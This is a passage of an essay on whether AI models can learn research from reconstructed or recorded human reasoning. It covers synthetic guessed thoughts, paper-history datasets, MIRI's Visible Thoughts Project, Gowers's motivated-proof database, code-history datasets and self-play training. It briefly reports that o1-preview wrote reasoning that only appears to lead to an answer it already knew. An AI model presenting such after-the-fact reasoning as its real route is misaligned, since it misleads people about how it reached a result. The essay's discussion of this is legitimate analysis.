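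Nobody recorded Z, so a model guesses the thought from the text, using another probability, q(Z | X). In the first experiment, Ruan and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, to make the guesses. They cut each web page into chunks of about eight sentences. GPT-4o-mini received each chunk with the three before it and wrote down the background knowledge and reasoning that seemed to be missing. One page explained principal component analysis, a way of summarising data with fewer numbers, and told readers to shift the data so that their average is zero. The guessed thought explained that the variances come out wrong otherwise.

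They then tossed a coin for each chunk to decide whether the learner saw the thought or the text first. Seeing the thought first taught it to think before writing, and seeing the text first taught it to guess the thoughts for itself. Special markers separated thoughts from text.

The experiment tested learning from scarce data. Each learner was a copy of TinyLlama with a training budget of 8 billion tokens. All but one had only the same 480 million tokens of human text to work from, while the exception got 8 billion tokens of fresh text, nearly seventeen times as much. GSM8K consists of school word problems, and MMLU-STEM of multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics.

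| Training text | MATH | GSM8K | MMLU-STEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 480 million tokens, repeated | 5.74% | 5.76% | 27.31% |
| 8 billion tokens of fresh text | 11.18% | 13.27% | 30.63% |
| Paraphrases of the 480 million | 11.06% | 12.43% | 31.40% |
| Paraphrases with reasoning steps added | 19.36% | 21.08% | 34.51% |
| The 480 million with guessed thoughts | 25.38% | 33.59% | 35.87% |

The guessed thoughts did better than seventeen times as much real text. But the table shows that a good part of the gain comes from seeing reasoning written out at all, since paraphrases with added steps reached 19.36% on MATH. The pairing also mattered, because the score on MATH fell to 22.38% when Ruan and colleagues mixed the thoughts with chunks they didn't belong to.

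All this relied on GPT-4o-mini, which was far better at mathematics than TinyLlama. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that the final model can't be much better than whatever does the guessing, and so they built a loop in which the learner takes over the job:

1. Train the learner on a small amount of text, 240 million tokens, with thoughts from GPT-4o-mini.
2. Have the learner itself guess four thoughts for each chunk of a much larger collection, 1.92 billion tokens.
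3. Give each guess a weight, w = p(Z, X) / q(Z | X), and pick one of the four at random, with heavier guesses more likely.
4. Train a new learner on the text and the chosen thoughts, and go back to step 2.

The weight is high when the thought is simple and makes the text easy to predict, and lower when the learner was likely to propose that thought anyway. Suppose the learner is equally likely to propose either of two thoughts. The first takes 30 bits to write, and the text then takes 10 more. The second takes 25 bits, and the text then takes 18. The totals are 40 and 43 bits, and each extra bit halves the probability, so the first thought has eight times the weight of the second and the learner picks it eight times out of nine.

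Scores on MATH rose for three rounds and then levelled off, though with some fine-tuning on similar problems the gains lasted into the fourth. The learners also beat models trained for the same amount on the raw text alone, and generating eight guesses per chunk worked better than four. But scores on GSM8K fell from round to round unless the models got some fine-tuning first, possibly because so much mathematical text made them worse at reading ordinary English.

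Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, tested the idea on general web text instead of mathematics. They trained a model with 300 million weights on 200 million tokens of real text and measured how well it predicted web pages it hadn't seen. With 32 paraphrases of every page, it did as well as it would have with 1.48 times as much real text, and further paraphrases would probably have added little. With 32 guessed thoughts inserted into every page, the figure was 1.80 and still rising as more were added.

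Applied to thirty great researchers, a factor of 1.8 would make their 9 million tokens as useful as about 16 million. That would be like finding another 24 researchers of the same standard, but the total would still be tiny next to the output of the most-cited 1%, who wrote some 3,600 times as much as the thirty. The factor could be very different for a large model or for research papers, and Kim and colleagues measured how well models predicted typical web pages, not exceptional ones. They also worried more about distillation with guessed thoughts than with paraphrases, because the model that wrote the thoughts was much stronger than the learner.

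All these models were tiny by the standards of 2026. TinyLlama's best score on MATH was 25%, while the model that was fine-tuned to make s1 already scored 84%. A method that helps a weak model understand web pages about school mathematics may do much less for a strong model that already understands them.

### Rebuilding how a paper came about

Two projects from 2026 apply reconstruction to research papers. In *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 1.8 million arXiv papers and had a model invent a history of how each was written. The history starts with a request to write the paper, followed by a plan. Each original section then appears word for word, after a passage of deliberation about what it should do. The abstract comes last, after a review of the whole paper. The added text brought the total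 from 30 billion tokens to nearly 60 billion.

They then trained a model with 7 billion weights on these histories and compared it with one trained on the same papers as plain text. GPT-5.5 scored the models on a range of writing tasks. The model trained on plain papers averaged 52.12, hardly better than the 51.90 of a model trained without the papers. Training on the histories raised the average to as much as 54.34. Two other models also judged the history-trained model's writing to be better, but no people judged it. Scores in mathematics, science and programming hardly changed, at 46.82 compared with 46.32 for the model trained without the papers.

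The smallest of the three models that wrote histories, with 4 billion weights, produced the best training text on average, ahead of one nearly seven times its size. It narrated its thinking more, with words like "imagine" and "walking through", while the largest wrote more formal prose. If the histories had helped by recovering how scientists think, the stronger model should have had the advantage. The result fits better with the idea that the learner benefits from seeing any explicit planning, roughly as s1 benefited from reasoning that ended in wrong answers.

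Xu and colleagues say that the authors' real deliberation "remains unknown". Where somebody has recorded such deliberation, it differs from the imaginary histories. In those histories, sections appear in their published order and are never revised, because the procedure keeps the original text. Faraday wrote his introduction late, and the California group usually rewrote nearly everything between versions. A model trained on the imaginary histories learns to plan a paper and then write the final text on the first attempt.

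*Sci-Reasoning* (Liu, Harmon and Zhang, 2026) reconstructs how researchers get an idea from earlier work, before they write the paper. It covers 3,819 papers that the three main machine-learning conferences picked for talks or special attention between 2023 and 2025, roughly the top 1% to 5% of submissions. GPT-5 read each paper, named the five to ten earlier works that mattered most to it, and labelled what each contributed, such as a method or a problem to solve. It then wrote a story of 200 to 400 words about how the new idea came out of those works.

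They checked GPT-5's accuracy on 30 papers from areas they knew well enough to say which earlier works had mattered. It found 89.73% of those works. For the full collection, GPT-5 rated its own confidence, and when that was low, models from two other companies also looked at the paper. If the models disagreed, an expert decided. Experts concentrated on about 3% of the papers, or some 115.

This is a more serious check than the other reconstructions got, but it covers the easier half of the task. The 89.73% is a score for naming the right earlier works, not for the stories, and those works are usually in the reference list with a phrase like "building upon" next to them. Liu and colleagues also kept adjusting their instructions until GPT-5's output matched what they knew, so the figure may be too high for papers in unfamiliar areas. A model's confidence in its own story is weak evidence that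 the story is true.

The most common pattern in Sci-Reasoning, found in 24.2% of the papers, is that researchers found a specific limitation in earlier work and recast the problem to get around it. Machine-learning papers are expected to begin this way regardless of how the research happened, though a quarter of good machine-learning research may well happen like this. If GPT-5 had analyzed the California paper whose argument changed completely between submissions, it would have identified the final argument as the origin of the idea.

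When Liu and colleagues gave models the earlier works behind a paper and asked what research would follow, the best accuracy was 49.35%. This is less impressive than it first appears because GPT-5 had picked those five to ten works after reading the finished paper. A researcher at the time had thousands of papers to choose from, and noticing which ones belonged together was a large part of having the idea.

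### Plausible thoughts and real ones

Ruan's loop favours simple thoughts that make the published text easy to predict. This is sensible for most text, because the simplest explanation of a standard step is usually right. A good guess could fill a gap like the satellite correction in the Milky Way paper.

The rule is most likely to go wrong on text by great researchers. The thought that best predicts Wiles's use of the prime 3 is a good reason for using 3, and including several months of work on the prime 2 would make the explanation longer without being needed for the prediction. Pasteur's case is worse, because the published account of the anthrax vaccine is easiest to predict from the oxygen method. The procedure would therefore give a low weight to the chemical he really used and reconstruct the version he wanted people to believe.

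When a computer can recalculate the result, as with the Milky Way paper, a developer can at least throw out the guesses that don't reproduce it. This narrows down what the astronomers did, but not why they did it, and in mathematics several routes often lead to the same theorem.

A guessed thought may be useful even when it is historically wrong, because a good route to the formula for y can help train a model to do mathematics whether or not anyone ever took it. It is less clear whether a model can write a good route to an idea that it couldn't have had itself. The limit that Ruan and colleagues describe, that the final model can't do much better than the guesser, suggests that it can't. But the guesser has already seen the answer, and explaining a clever step is generally easier than thinking of it. A model could therefore plausibly write thoughts that are somewhat better than its own unaided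 work, train on them, and improve. The rise over three or four rounds in the loop is evidence that this happens, at least for a small model and school-level problems.

A writer who knows the answer can also easily cheat by writing thoughts that only appear to lead to it. o1-preview did this in Cantor's proof when it wrote "an important question arises", which doesn't explain how anyone would have thought of the question. A learner trained on many such sentences would become good at making surprising steps look expected, but it would still have to find those steps. It is unknown whether a strong model from 2026 would write better thoughts for a lemma like Croot, Lev and Pach's. If it would, it probably already needs less help from the great researchers' papers.

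Reconstruction also changes whom the learner imitates. In Ruan's main experiment, GPT-4o-mini wrote about 70% of the text. In Yang's, the ratio of generated text to source articles was 350 to 1. Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitation learners are probably safe depends on the learner becoming hard to tell apart from a person, but a system trained on this kind of text would mostly learn to resemble another language model. This matters little to someone who only wants better mathematics, but a lot to alignment researchers who want a copy of a particular colleague.

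## The view that the missing record can be collected

A developer could ask great researchers what they were thinking instead of having a model guess. Galois is dead, and Wiles has probably forgotten most of what he was thinking in 1988, but the best living researchers could start keeping a record now. People who take this view mostly agree with Gowers that papers leave out the most instructive part of research. They think money, good software and some goodwill could fill the gap.

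### A year of dictation

If a thousand elite researchers each dictated 5,000 words about their work on 200 days of the year, they would produce a billion words a year. At a normal speaking speed, each would spend a little over half an hour a day dictating. The total is close to the 1.2 billion words that the round-number sum gave for everything the thousand had published in their careers, and more than four times the better estimate of 230 million. It is also over 300 times the roughly 3 million words that today's thousand best researchers have left in public about their research process.

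The plan's rate of a million words a year is high but plausible. Faraday's diary averages about 25,000 words a year over forty years. In 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, estimated that skilled writers could produce 30 million words of mostly written-out thoughts in 20 author-years, or 1.5 million words per writer per year. Those writers would have had no other job.

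This calculation doesn't account for how little happens on most days. If Wiles had dictated throughout his eight years on Fermat's Last Theorem, he would have left about 8 million words, a hundred times the length of his paper. The entry for 19 September 1994, when he saw how to repair the proof, would make up 0.06% of them. The other entries would still be worth having, since they would include his move from the prime 2 to the prime 3 and his decision to drop an approach in 1991. But much of the text would describe calculations that any good number theorist would have done the same way. If, as a guess, one day in fifty contains a choice that a competent colleague wouldn't have made, only 20 million of the billion words would be useful, which is still about seven times today's public record.

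Even the full billion words, or about 1.3 billion tokens, would be 0.013% of a 10-trillion-token training set, so a developer would have to fine-tune on them separately, as with the papers.

### Paying people to write down their thoughts

MIRI's estimate came from an attempt to buy a record of thinking, though not about research. In late 2021 it announced the Visible Thoughts Project, which asked writers for text adventures, games in which a player types what a character does and a "dungeon master" describes what happens next. MIRI wanted the writers to set down the dungeon master's thoughts before each piece of the story. In its example, a student at a magical academy hears a shout at breakfast. The thoughts record that the shout came from a fire mage who has just found a zombie, and that the student's roommate knows who is shouting but not about the zombie.

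MIRI wanted a model that writes its thoughts before its story, so that people could read the thoughts, change them and see how the story changes. It chose fiction because models were already good at writing English paragraphs, and because an author can fairly easily explain why they put a zombie in a scene.

A full run had about 1,000 steps and 300,000 words, which MIRI expected to take a skilled writer two months. It offered $20,000 for each of the first ten runs and $1 million for a hundred more. The larger offer works out to about 3 cents a word, so the billion words of dictation would cost about $33 million. A large AI company could easily afford that, although great mathematicians would probably charge more than fiction writers.

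Getting the runs written seems to have been the harder part. MIRI had already tried to build the dataset privately in mid-2021 and found the work too slow. In January 2022 it accepted its first partial run, paying $5,320 for 266 steps. By March 2023 it had withdrawn the $20,000 prizes and was paying $10 a step for new runs, half the original rate. It stopped recruiting writers that October and closed the project on 31 May 2024. (One MIRI page gives the closing year as 2023, which would put the closure before the end of recruitment.) MIRI's closing notices include neither a reason nor a count of finished runs.

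One plausible reason is that by 2024 nobody needed 30 million words of annotated fiction to get a model to show its thoughts. In January 2022, Google researchers had shown that a large model would write out its reasoning step by step if the prompt contained a few examples of such reasoning. Whether those thoughts drive the model's answers is a separate problem.

People who commented on the announcement found two weaknesses that would also affect a record of research. The format doesn't guarantee that the thoughts came first, because a writer can invent the scene and then fill in reasons for it. One commenter suggested that one person write the thoughts and another continue the story from them, with no other contact, so that the thoughts would have to contain what the story needed. Another pointed out that game masters don't spend equal effort on every step. They plan a great deal beforehand,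 get through many exchanges with little thought and think hard about a few. A daily quota of 5,000 words would have the same problem, because researchers would pad out the dull days and run out of time on the good ones.

### Proofs that nobody types

Gowers considered simply inviting mathematicians to send accounts of how they found their proofs to his database of motivated proofs, which is close to the dictation plan, but he decided against it for four reasons. People forget where an idea came from, sometimes within seconds, as they forget a dream. An idea that seems obvious to one person doesn't to another. Mathematicians also mean different things by "motivated", so the collection would be a jumble without heavy editing. And an account may contain too much about the person and too little about why anyone could have found the proof.

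Gowers (2026) later gives an example of the first problem in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, where he recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about eleven. He wrote down the cubes, took the differences between neighbours, then the differences of those, and eventually found that doing this to nth powers always ends in a constant, n!. He warns that he has partly reconstructed the story from the few memories that remain after half a century.

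Mathematicians forget how they worked, which is a strong argument against asking them afterwards but a weaker one against having them talk while they work. Gowers also objects to accounts that are too personal, because he wants to teach machines to find proofs and one mathematician's quirks are noise for that purpose. Alignment researchers who want a copy of a particular colleague would need those quirks.

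He therefore planned to collect *structured motivated proofs*, which contributors build from standard moves. Someone working on a problem is always in a *proof-discovery state*, which contains the questions they have asked so far, the results they have proved and the connections between them. For example, one question may be a special case of another, or a positive answer to one may give a counterexample to another. A *move* takes them from one state to the next.

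Some moves are ordinary logic, and others are closer to how mathematicians think. Suppose f(x) is e raised to some polynomial, and the goal is to show that f(z) = 1 for some z. A mathematician notices without really thinking that f is continuous, and remembers that the intermediate-value theorem gives solutions to equations of this kind. Gowers calls this move *library extraction*. Another move is to ask a related question, such as whether the result still holds without one of its assumptions. If it does, the assumption was a distraction, and if it doesn't, the counterexample may show how to use the assumption.

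The most important moves deal with objects that a proof needs but doesn't yet have. A contributor isn't allowed to produce a surprising object from nowhere, but can use something already in the state or an extreme case, such as the smallest possible example. Otherwise they put in a placeholder, carry on as if they had the object, and write down each property it turns out to need. They then look for something with those properties, which may be easier than the original problem.

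The software enforces this by not letting contributors type in data. They can select expressions, click buttons, choose from short menus, and accept or reject obvious suggestions. In the proof that 1 + x has an inverse, a contributor couldn't enter the formula 1 − x + x² − … and would have to start with a placeholder for y. To reach the version with unknown coefficients, they would also need a move for building expressions out of 1 and x. Gowers expected early users to find such moves missing, and planned to add them.

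As a rule of thumb, Gowers counts a suggestion as obvious if it is one of the first things ChatGPT produces when the prompt doesn't give the answer away. When he asked for results that might help to solve f(z) = 1, the intermediate-value theorem came second. This was a sensible test in 2025, but it gets looser as models improve. If a newer model immediately suggests something like Croot, Lev and Pach's lemma, the lemma counts as obvious, and the database entry won't explain where it came from. Gowers expected the occasional unexplained idea to get in this way and planned to pay moderators to catch them, but he wrote before models could produce so many.

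The project is one of 29 supported by the AI for Math Fund, which awards up to $1 million to each. According to the University of Cambridge, the fund drew 280 applications, and its backer, the trading firm XTX Markets, doubled it to $18 million. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Databases of Structured Motivated Proofs* describes a second database that the team will build alongside the first, in which the moves are written in Lean.

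The target was around 1,000 entries by the autumn of 2027, which Gowers called quite ambitious. Even a dataset that small may be useful, since s1 and LIMO changed how a model reasons with no more than 1,000 examples. If the models have already learned most of the moves, a thousand careful proofs could plausibly train them to use those moves instead of guessing.

Gowers wanted the platform ready by the end of 2025, but it is behind schedule. In his Cambridge talk of March 2026, he demonstrated a working prototype, built mainly by his student Anand Tadipatri, but described it as "very preliminary". Gowers's blog posts from then until August were about other subjects.

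Meanwhile the case for the project weakened. In September 2026 Gowers wrote that his group had been trying to get computers to prove interesting theorems by understanding how people do it. Language models could now clearly do it without those insights, he wrote, so one of the group's main motivations "has disappeared". He said that they had had to "swallow the bitter lesson", a reference to an essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods with a lot of computing power end up beating methods built on human knowledge of a subject. Gowers still thinks that understanding how people find proofs is valuable.

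This is a big concession from the person who argued most clearly that AI needed such data. But nobody has trained a model on the database, so it remains untested. A model trained on motivated proofs might still find ideas with far less computation, or explain them better.

### Decisions hidden in code histories

Other researchers have looked for records that people already leave behind. Programmers commonly use Git, which stores every saved change to a project, called a commit, with its date. Machine-learning researchers often put their code on GitHub, sometimes with the commits from before the paper. *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used these histories to build a dataset called ResearchTrails.

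Gong and colleagues started with about 15,000 papers from 2022 to 2025 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, and could match about 5,000 to a code repository. Most of those repositories were unusable, often because the researchers had uploaded the code when the work was nearly over. Gong and colleagues kept a repository only if it had at least five commits before the paper appeared, spread over at least thirty days, and passed a few other checks. This left 677, of which 599 yielded enough material. So about 4% of the papers came with a usable record, even though researchers in this field share code unusually often.

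A language model then read the changes in order and grouped them into research decisions. For example, one commit might change the part of a model that routes data, the next might update a training script, and a third might plot the results, all as part of a single decision to study a new router as an alternative to the old one. The language model had to support each decision with an exact piece of the changed code, and the software discarded any decision without valid evidence. More than half of the commits were unrelated to research decisions.

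The dataset contains 13,271 decisions, with a median of 15 per project. About half changed the experiments, 39% changed the method, and the rest removed or altered parts of the method to see how much they mattered. By the end of the projects, 76.3% of the decisions were still in effect, and the researchers had replaced 12.1% and dropped 11.5%. Real research probably contains more dead ends, since many people try an idea first and save it only if it looks promising. If each decision takes about 50 words to describe, which is a guess, the dataset is about 660,000 words long, or two-thirds the length of Faraday's diary.

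Gong and colleagues tested whether this record helps a model predict what researchers do next. They gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, the first one, two or three decisions of a project it hadn't seen and asked it to predict the next decision. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compared each answer with what the researchers had done, awarding up to two points for dealing with the same part of the project and up to two more for proposing the same kind of action. In some versions of the test, the small model also had examples from other projects, or general advice that a model had drawn from them.

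| Help given to the model | After 1 decision | After 2 | After 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.26 | 1.29 | 1.45 | 1.33 |
| Histories of two random projects | 1.24 | 1.22 | 1.27 | 1.24 |
| Histories of the two most relevant projects | 1.36 | 1.46 | 1.50 | 1.44 |
| Advice drawn from finished papers | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.27 | 1.33 |
| Advice drawn from histories in shuffled order | 1.36 | 1.31 | 1.39 | 1.35 |
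| Advice drawn from histories | 1.70 | 1.56 | 1.61 | 1.62 |

On average, advice from finished papers was no better than no advice, while advice from the histories raised the score by 0.29. Shuffling the decisions removed nearly all of the gain, so their order seems to matter. This is the most direct evidence that a process record teaches something papers don't, because both kinds of record were tested on the same task.

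The effect is still modest on a scale that goes up to four, and suggestions score well for matching what the researchers did, whether or not it was a good idea, so a brilliant suggestion that none of them thought of would score close to zero. Advice from papers also helped noticeably after a single decision, so papers are of some use for this, and the small model might have needed more help than a strong one would. A NeurIPS paper is a real achievement, but few of the authors would be on anyone's list of a thousand elite researchers.

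The advice from the histories included things a good supervisor might tell a student, such as to build a small problem that isolates the possible causes before changing the method when several could explain a result. In two examples from Gong and colleagues, such advice led GPT-5.6 Sol to suggest identifying the faulty component before trying a remedy.

They also trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to write the next decision. The model kept getting better at predicting the wording of decisions it hadn't seen, but with so little data, the quality of its own suggestions stopped improving after three passes. Reinforcement learning, with the similarity score as the reward, then raised that quality from 1.20 to 1.51, so even a model trained to copy researchers needed some practice to improve further.

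### Publishing the whole path

Code histories exist because programmers need them. Getting a fuller record of research requires making it equally convenient to keep. Liu and colleagues point out that journals of negative results and similar reforms struggled because documentation was unrewarded extra work. They think AI agents change this, because a researcher's conversation with an agent is already a written record.

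One proposal is to replace the paper with a package of files that an agent can use directly. Separate parts contain the claims and reasoning, the code, and the raw results. The part that matters most for an imitator is a tree of everything the researchers tried. For each dead end, it includes the original hypothesis, how it failed and the lesson.

A tool called the Live Research Manager fills in the tree. It runs only at the end of each session, when it goes through the conversation between the researcher and the agent and files the decisions, experiments, dead ends and changes of direction. It labels each entry to show whether the researcher proposed it, the AI suggested it, the AI carried it out or the researcher revised it. An AI's suggestion keeps that label until the researcher explicitly confirms it. Without these labels, a model trained on a great researcher's logs would have no way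 to separate the researcher's ideas from the AI's.

In tests, agents working from these packages answered 93.7% of questions about the research correctly, compared with 72.4% for agents given the paper and its code. They reproduced 64.4% of results, compared with 57.4%. Liu and colleagues also gave agents five open-ended research tasks, along with records of what earlier attempts had tried. The records of failure sped the agents up, but could also keep a capable agent from trying approaches the earlier attempts hadn't explored.

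That drawback could be serious for an imitator of great researchers. Wiles dropped an approach in 1991 and later went back to it. A log from that year might have marked the approach as a dead end, and an agent that trusted the log would never have returned to it. A record of failures is more useful if it includes how hard somebody tried and why they stopped.

Conversation logs also record only the part of a researcher's thinking that they type. Someone who thinks for a week and then gives the agent a one-line instruction adds only that line to the log. As agents take over more of the work, a larger part of each log will be the agent's own reasoning.

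AI companies are best placed to collect these logs, since the conversations run on their computers. The user chats in Claude Opus 5's training text probably include some excellent researchers' working conversations. Companies also pay specialists to write out solutions and grade models' answers. But they publish little about what they collect, and there is no public estimate of how much of it comes from elite researchers.

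For academics, the obstacle is mostly credit, and some people in mathematics want to change that because of AI. In *If math is more than proof* (2026), Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, proposes that new and compelling "motivated explanations" should earn the kind of academic credit that proofs of open problems have earned until now. He argues that proofs used to be a sign of human understanding, but they no longer are when a machine can produce them without it. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) gives recommendations from 32 mathematicians who met that October. They want universities to change their incentives, and publications to make room for databases, interactive work and exposition.

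Both proposals are meant to help people understand mathematics, and they would also produce better training text. But an explanation written for credit is likely to resemble the five pages in Wiles's introduction, which he wrote after he knew the answer. Rewarding clarity will produce clear accounts that leave out most of the confusion.

### Learning from failed reactions

A 2016 chemistry study, *Machine-learning-assisted materials discovery using failed experiments*, supports the idea that records of failure are worth collecting. Raccuglia, Elbert and colleagues at Haverford College worked on a class of crystals made of vanadium, selenium, oxygen and an organic ingredient. Chemists make these by heating the ingredients in a solvent, and often no crystal forms. Journals rarely publish such failures, which the Haverford team called "dark reactions".

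According to Scientific American's *Lab Failures Turn to Gold in Search for New Materials*, the team compiled a database of nearly 4,000 reactions that one laboratory had carried out over a decade. Many had failed, so nobody had digitised them. The team then trained a model to predict from the ingredients and conditions whether a reaction would work, and used it to recommend new reactions with organic ingredients that weren't in the database.

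The reactions the model recommended succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 78% for those people chose, so the model halved the failure rate. Fierce Biotech's *Machine learning tool mines lab notebooks for lessons from failed reactions* reports that these people had a combined ten years of experience with the materials, which makes them competent specialists but not elite chemists. ChemistryViews reports that the model did equally well whether or not a new ingredient resembled the old ones, which suggests it had learned something general about the chemistry. The team also used the model to draw up a decision tree that chemists could follow.

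A model that had seen only successful reactions would have had no way to learn what separates successes from failures, so the failures must have contributed a lot. The model learned from just the ingredients, the conditions and the outcome, with no reasoning in the notes, and did better than people who had years of intuition. For questions like this one, a developer could collect what people tried and how it turned out, without recording their thoughts.

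The question was unusually simple, though, with a yes-or-no answer, thousands of similar trials and a small set of variables. Wiles's proof had no such collection of trials behind it. The model was also a small special-purpose program rather than a language model, so the study gives little evidence about what a chatbot would gain from reading laboratory notebooks.

In a later experiment in inorganic chemistry, Duros, Grizou and colleagues found that people and robots did best as a team (*Intuition-Enabled Machine Learning Beats the Competition*, 2019). The experiment wasn't a repeat of the Haverford study, but it suggests that chemists still know useful things that a table of past reactions doesn't contain.

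*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* uses the Haverford result to argue that language models are affected by the same gap. For example, in the search for solid materials to replace the liquid in batteries, several groups may test a family of materials and drop it without anyone publishing the failure. The paper also cites a 2025 experiment in which language models in a simulated laboratory could extend known results but consistently failed to notice when the evidence meant they should abandon a hypothesis. The paper attributes this to the lack of failures in the training text. That is a reasonable guess, but to support it, the experiment would need a comparison with a model trained on failures.

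### Ideas that nobody can explain

The most basic doubt about this approach is that a complete record might still lack the important part. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow raises it in *Learning the Mathematical Process*, a December 2025 post on the blog Computational Complexity. He agrees about what papers omit, and says he has sometimes spent weeks on a theorem and then written up only the last day's work. He imagines giving every mathematician a camera that records every conversation and everything they write, including the ideas that fail. He doubts that many would give up their privacy and time to train systems that might replace them. Even with their help, he thinks the record probably wouldn't be enough, because most breakthroughs happen inside people's heads and the people who have them can rarely explain them.

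The problem is probably worse in laboratory sciences. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* draws on the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who argued that some knowledge can't be put into words. An experienced researcher can see that a curve has the wrong shape but can't fully explain how they know.

A camera might record more than Fortnow expects. In 2025 the cognitive scientist Tyler Marghetis and his colleagues published an analysis of videos of expert mathematicians looking for proofs at a blackboard. Shortly before a mathematician announced an insight, their movements between the things they had written became harder to predict. Dictation alone would miss this visible build-up to a sudden idea. But the build-up only indicates that an idea may be coming, not what it will be.

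An imitator also may not need an explanation. Few people can state the rules of grammar they follow, yet language models learned to write grammatical English from what people wrote. A record of what a mathematician tried just before and just after an idea could work in a similar way. Even if the record doesn't explain the idea, the model has to bridge a gap of ten minutes' thought, compared with several months for a paper.

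Models learned grammar from trillions of tokens of text, but breakthroughs are rare by definition. If each of the thousand researchers had one real breakthrough a year, which is generous, a year of recording would capture a thousand, spread over dozens of fields. That is as many examples as s1 used, and like those, they would probably only bring out an ability the model already had.

Gowers has tried a small version of Fortnow's camera by posting videos in which he solves problems in front of the viewer, as a commenter on the post noted. Another commenter predicted that a webcam in their office would mostly show them crying at a desk and occasionally knocking over a stack of books. Fortnow suggests that machines may have to learn as mathematicians do, through a long slog in graduate school and endless failure of their own.

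## The view that practice can replace the record

A machine can get through that slog much faster than a graduate student. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate very roughly that an OpenAI model used 1 to 20 million tokens for each result in a release of October 2026. OpenAI had tried the model on about 4,000 problems. If the failures used as many tokens as the successes, the model wrote between 4 billion and 80 billion tokens of attempts. Even the low figure is about a thousand times the 4 million or so tokens of public text in which today's thousand best researchers have recorded their own work.

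People who hold this view think a model can learn research from attempts like these, as long as it can reliably find out which ones worked. The model would still need the published literature, since it has to know what a lemma is before it can practise proving one. But it would have much less need for the thinking that researchers didn't write down, such as what Wiles was thinking in 1988.

### How a model learns from its own attempts

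Suppose the problem is a competition question with a known numerical answer. One common form of reinforcement learning treats it like this:

1. The model writes sixteen attempts. They differ because the model picks each token at random, according to its probabilities.
2. A program compares each final answer with the right one and scores the attempt 1 or 0.
3. The program averages the scores. If four attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so a right attempt is 0.75 above it and a wrong one is 0.25 below.
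4. Training makes every token in the right attempts more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to those differences.

A correct attempt may include a formula that failed, the model noticing the failure, and a second try. Training reinforces all of these steps. A model can therefore learn to look for an unused assumption, as in the proof that 1 + x has an inverse, without having read a proof in which someone does so. The method is crude because it also reinforces the useless steps in a correct attempt. Good habits win out only because, over a great many problems, they appear more often in correct attempts than in wrong ones.

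If all sixteen attempts at a problem fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a certain kind of problem once in 10,000 tries will succeed on only about one such problem in 600. So the model must already be able to solve some of the problems, and a language model gets that ability from pretraining on what people wrote.

### Go, with and without human games

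DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, ran a clean comparison of learning from a human record and learning from practice, using the board game Go. It first trained its program AlphaGo to imitate people, using about 30 million positions from strong players' online games, until the program's neural network could predict the human move 57% of the time. The network then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. Its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators, and AlphaGo had calculated about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play it.

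In 2017 David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without any human games. It knew the rules and began by playing at random. Before each move it ran 1,600 simulations of the game, which usually led to a better move than the network would have chosen without them. Training then adjusted the network to favour the moves the search had chosen and to predict the winner. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won all hundred games it played against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol.

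Silver and colleagues also trained the same kind of network on human games, as a control. That network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders, a capturing sequence that beginners learn almost immediately, only late in its training.

This is strong evidence that a system can learn Go without the record, but Go is unusually well suited to practice. Every game has a winner, so even games between very weak players produce a useful signal, and a program that plays itself always has an opponent of the right strength. A system working on an open problem in mathematics may fail a thousand times in a row and get no signal.

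### R1-Zero

In January 2025 DeepSeek tried something similar with a language model. It trained its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, by reinforcement learning alone, with no examples of good reasoning. The reward depended on whether the final answer was right and whether the response followed the required format. The result, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 71.0% on the 2024 AIME exams. During training its answers got longer, and it began to stop, reconsider and start again without being shown how.

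That is a bigger gain than s1 got from its 1,000 written examples, though the two started from different models. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. To train the finished model, R1, DeepSeek used a few thousand written examples at the start and more later, along with more reinforcement learning. R1's reasoning was easier to read, and it scored higher than R1-Zero.

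Despite its name, R1-Zero started with far more human knowledge than AlphaGo Zero did. DeepSeek had pretrained the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which must have included a lot of mathematics. The company later acknowledged that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may already have read a fair amount of step-by-step reasoning. R1-Zero shows that practice can replace *demonstrations* of reasoning, but the reinforcement learning probably brought out and strengthened abilities the base model already partly had, as Yang concluded about s1.

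### The 2025 prediction against the results of 2026

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) calls the summer of 2025, when models did well at the Olympiad, the tipping point. It also notes that Olympiad problems are puzzles with known answers, so the results would not necessarily carry over to research. In September 2025, Gowers predicted a plateau.

By the following May, Gowers was making what he called a fairly large revision. *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (Gowers, 2026) describes giving the model some open questions by the mathematician Mel Nathanson. Adding every pair of numbers in the set {1, 2, 3}, including each number to itself, gives five different sums. The set {1, 2, 4} gives six, the most that three numbers can give. Nathanson had proved that for every number of sums a set of k whole numbers can give, some set of k whole numbers below 2ᵏ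 gives exactly that many. He asked whether the numbers could be smaller.

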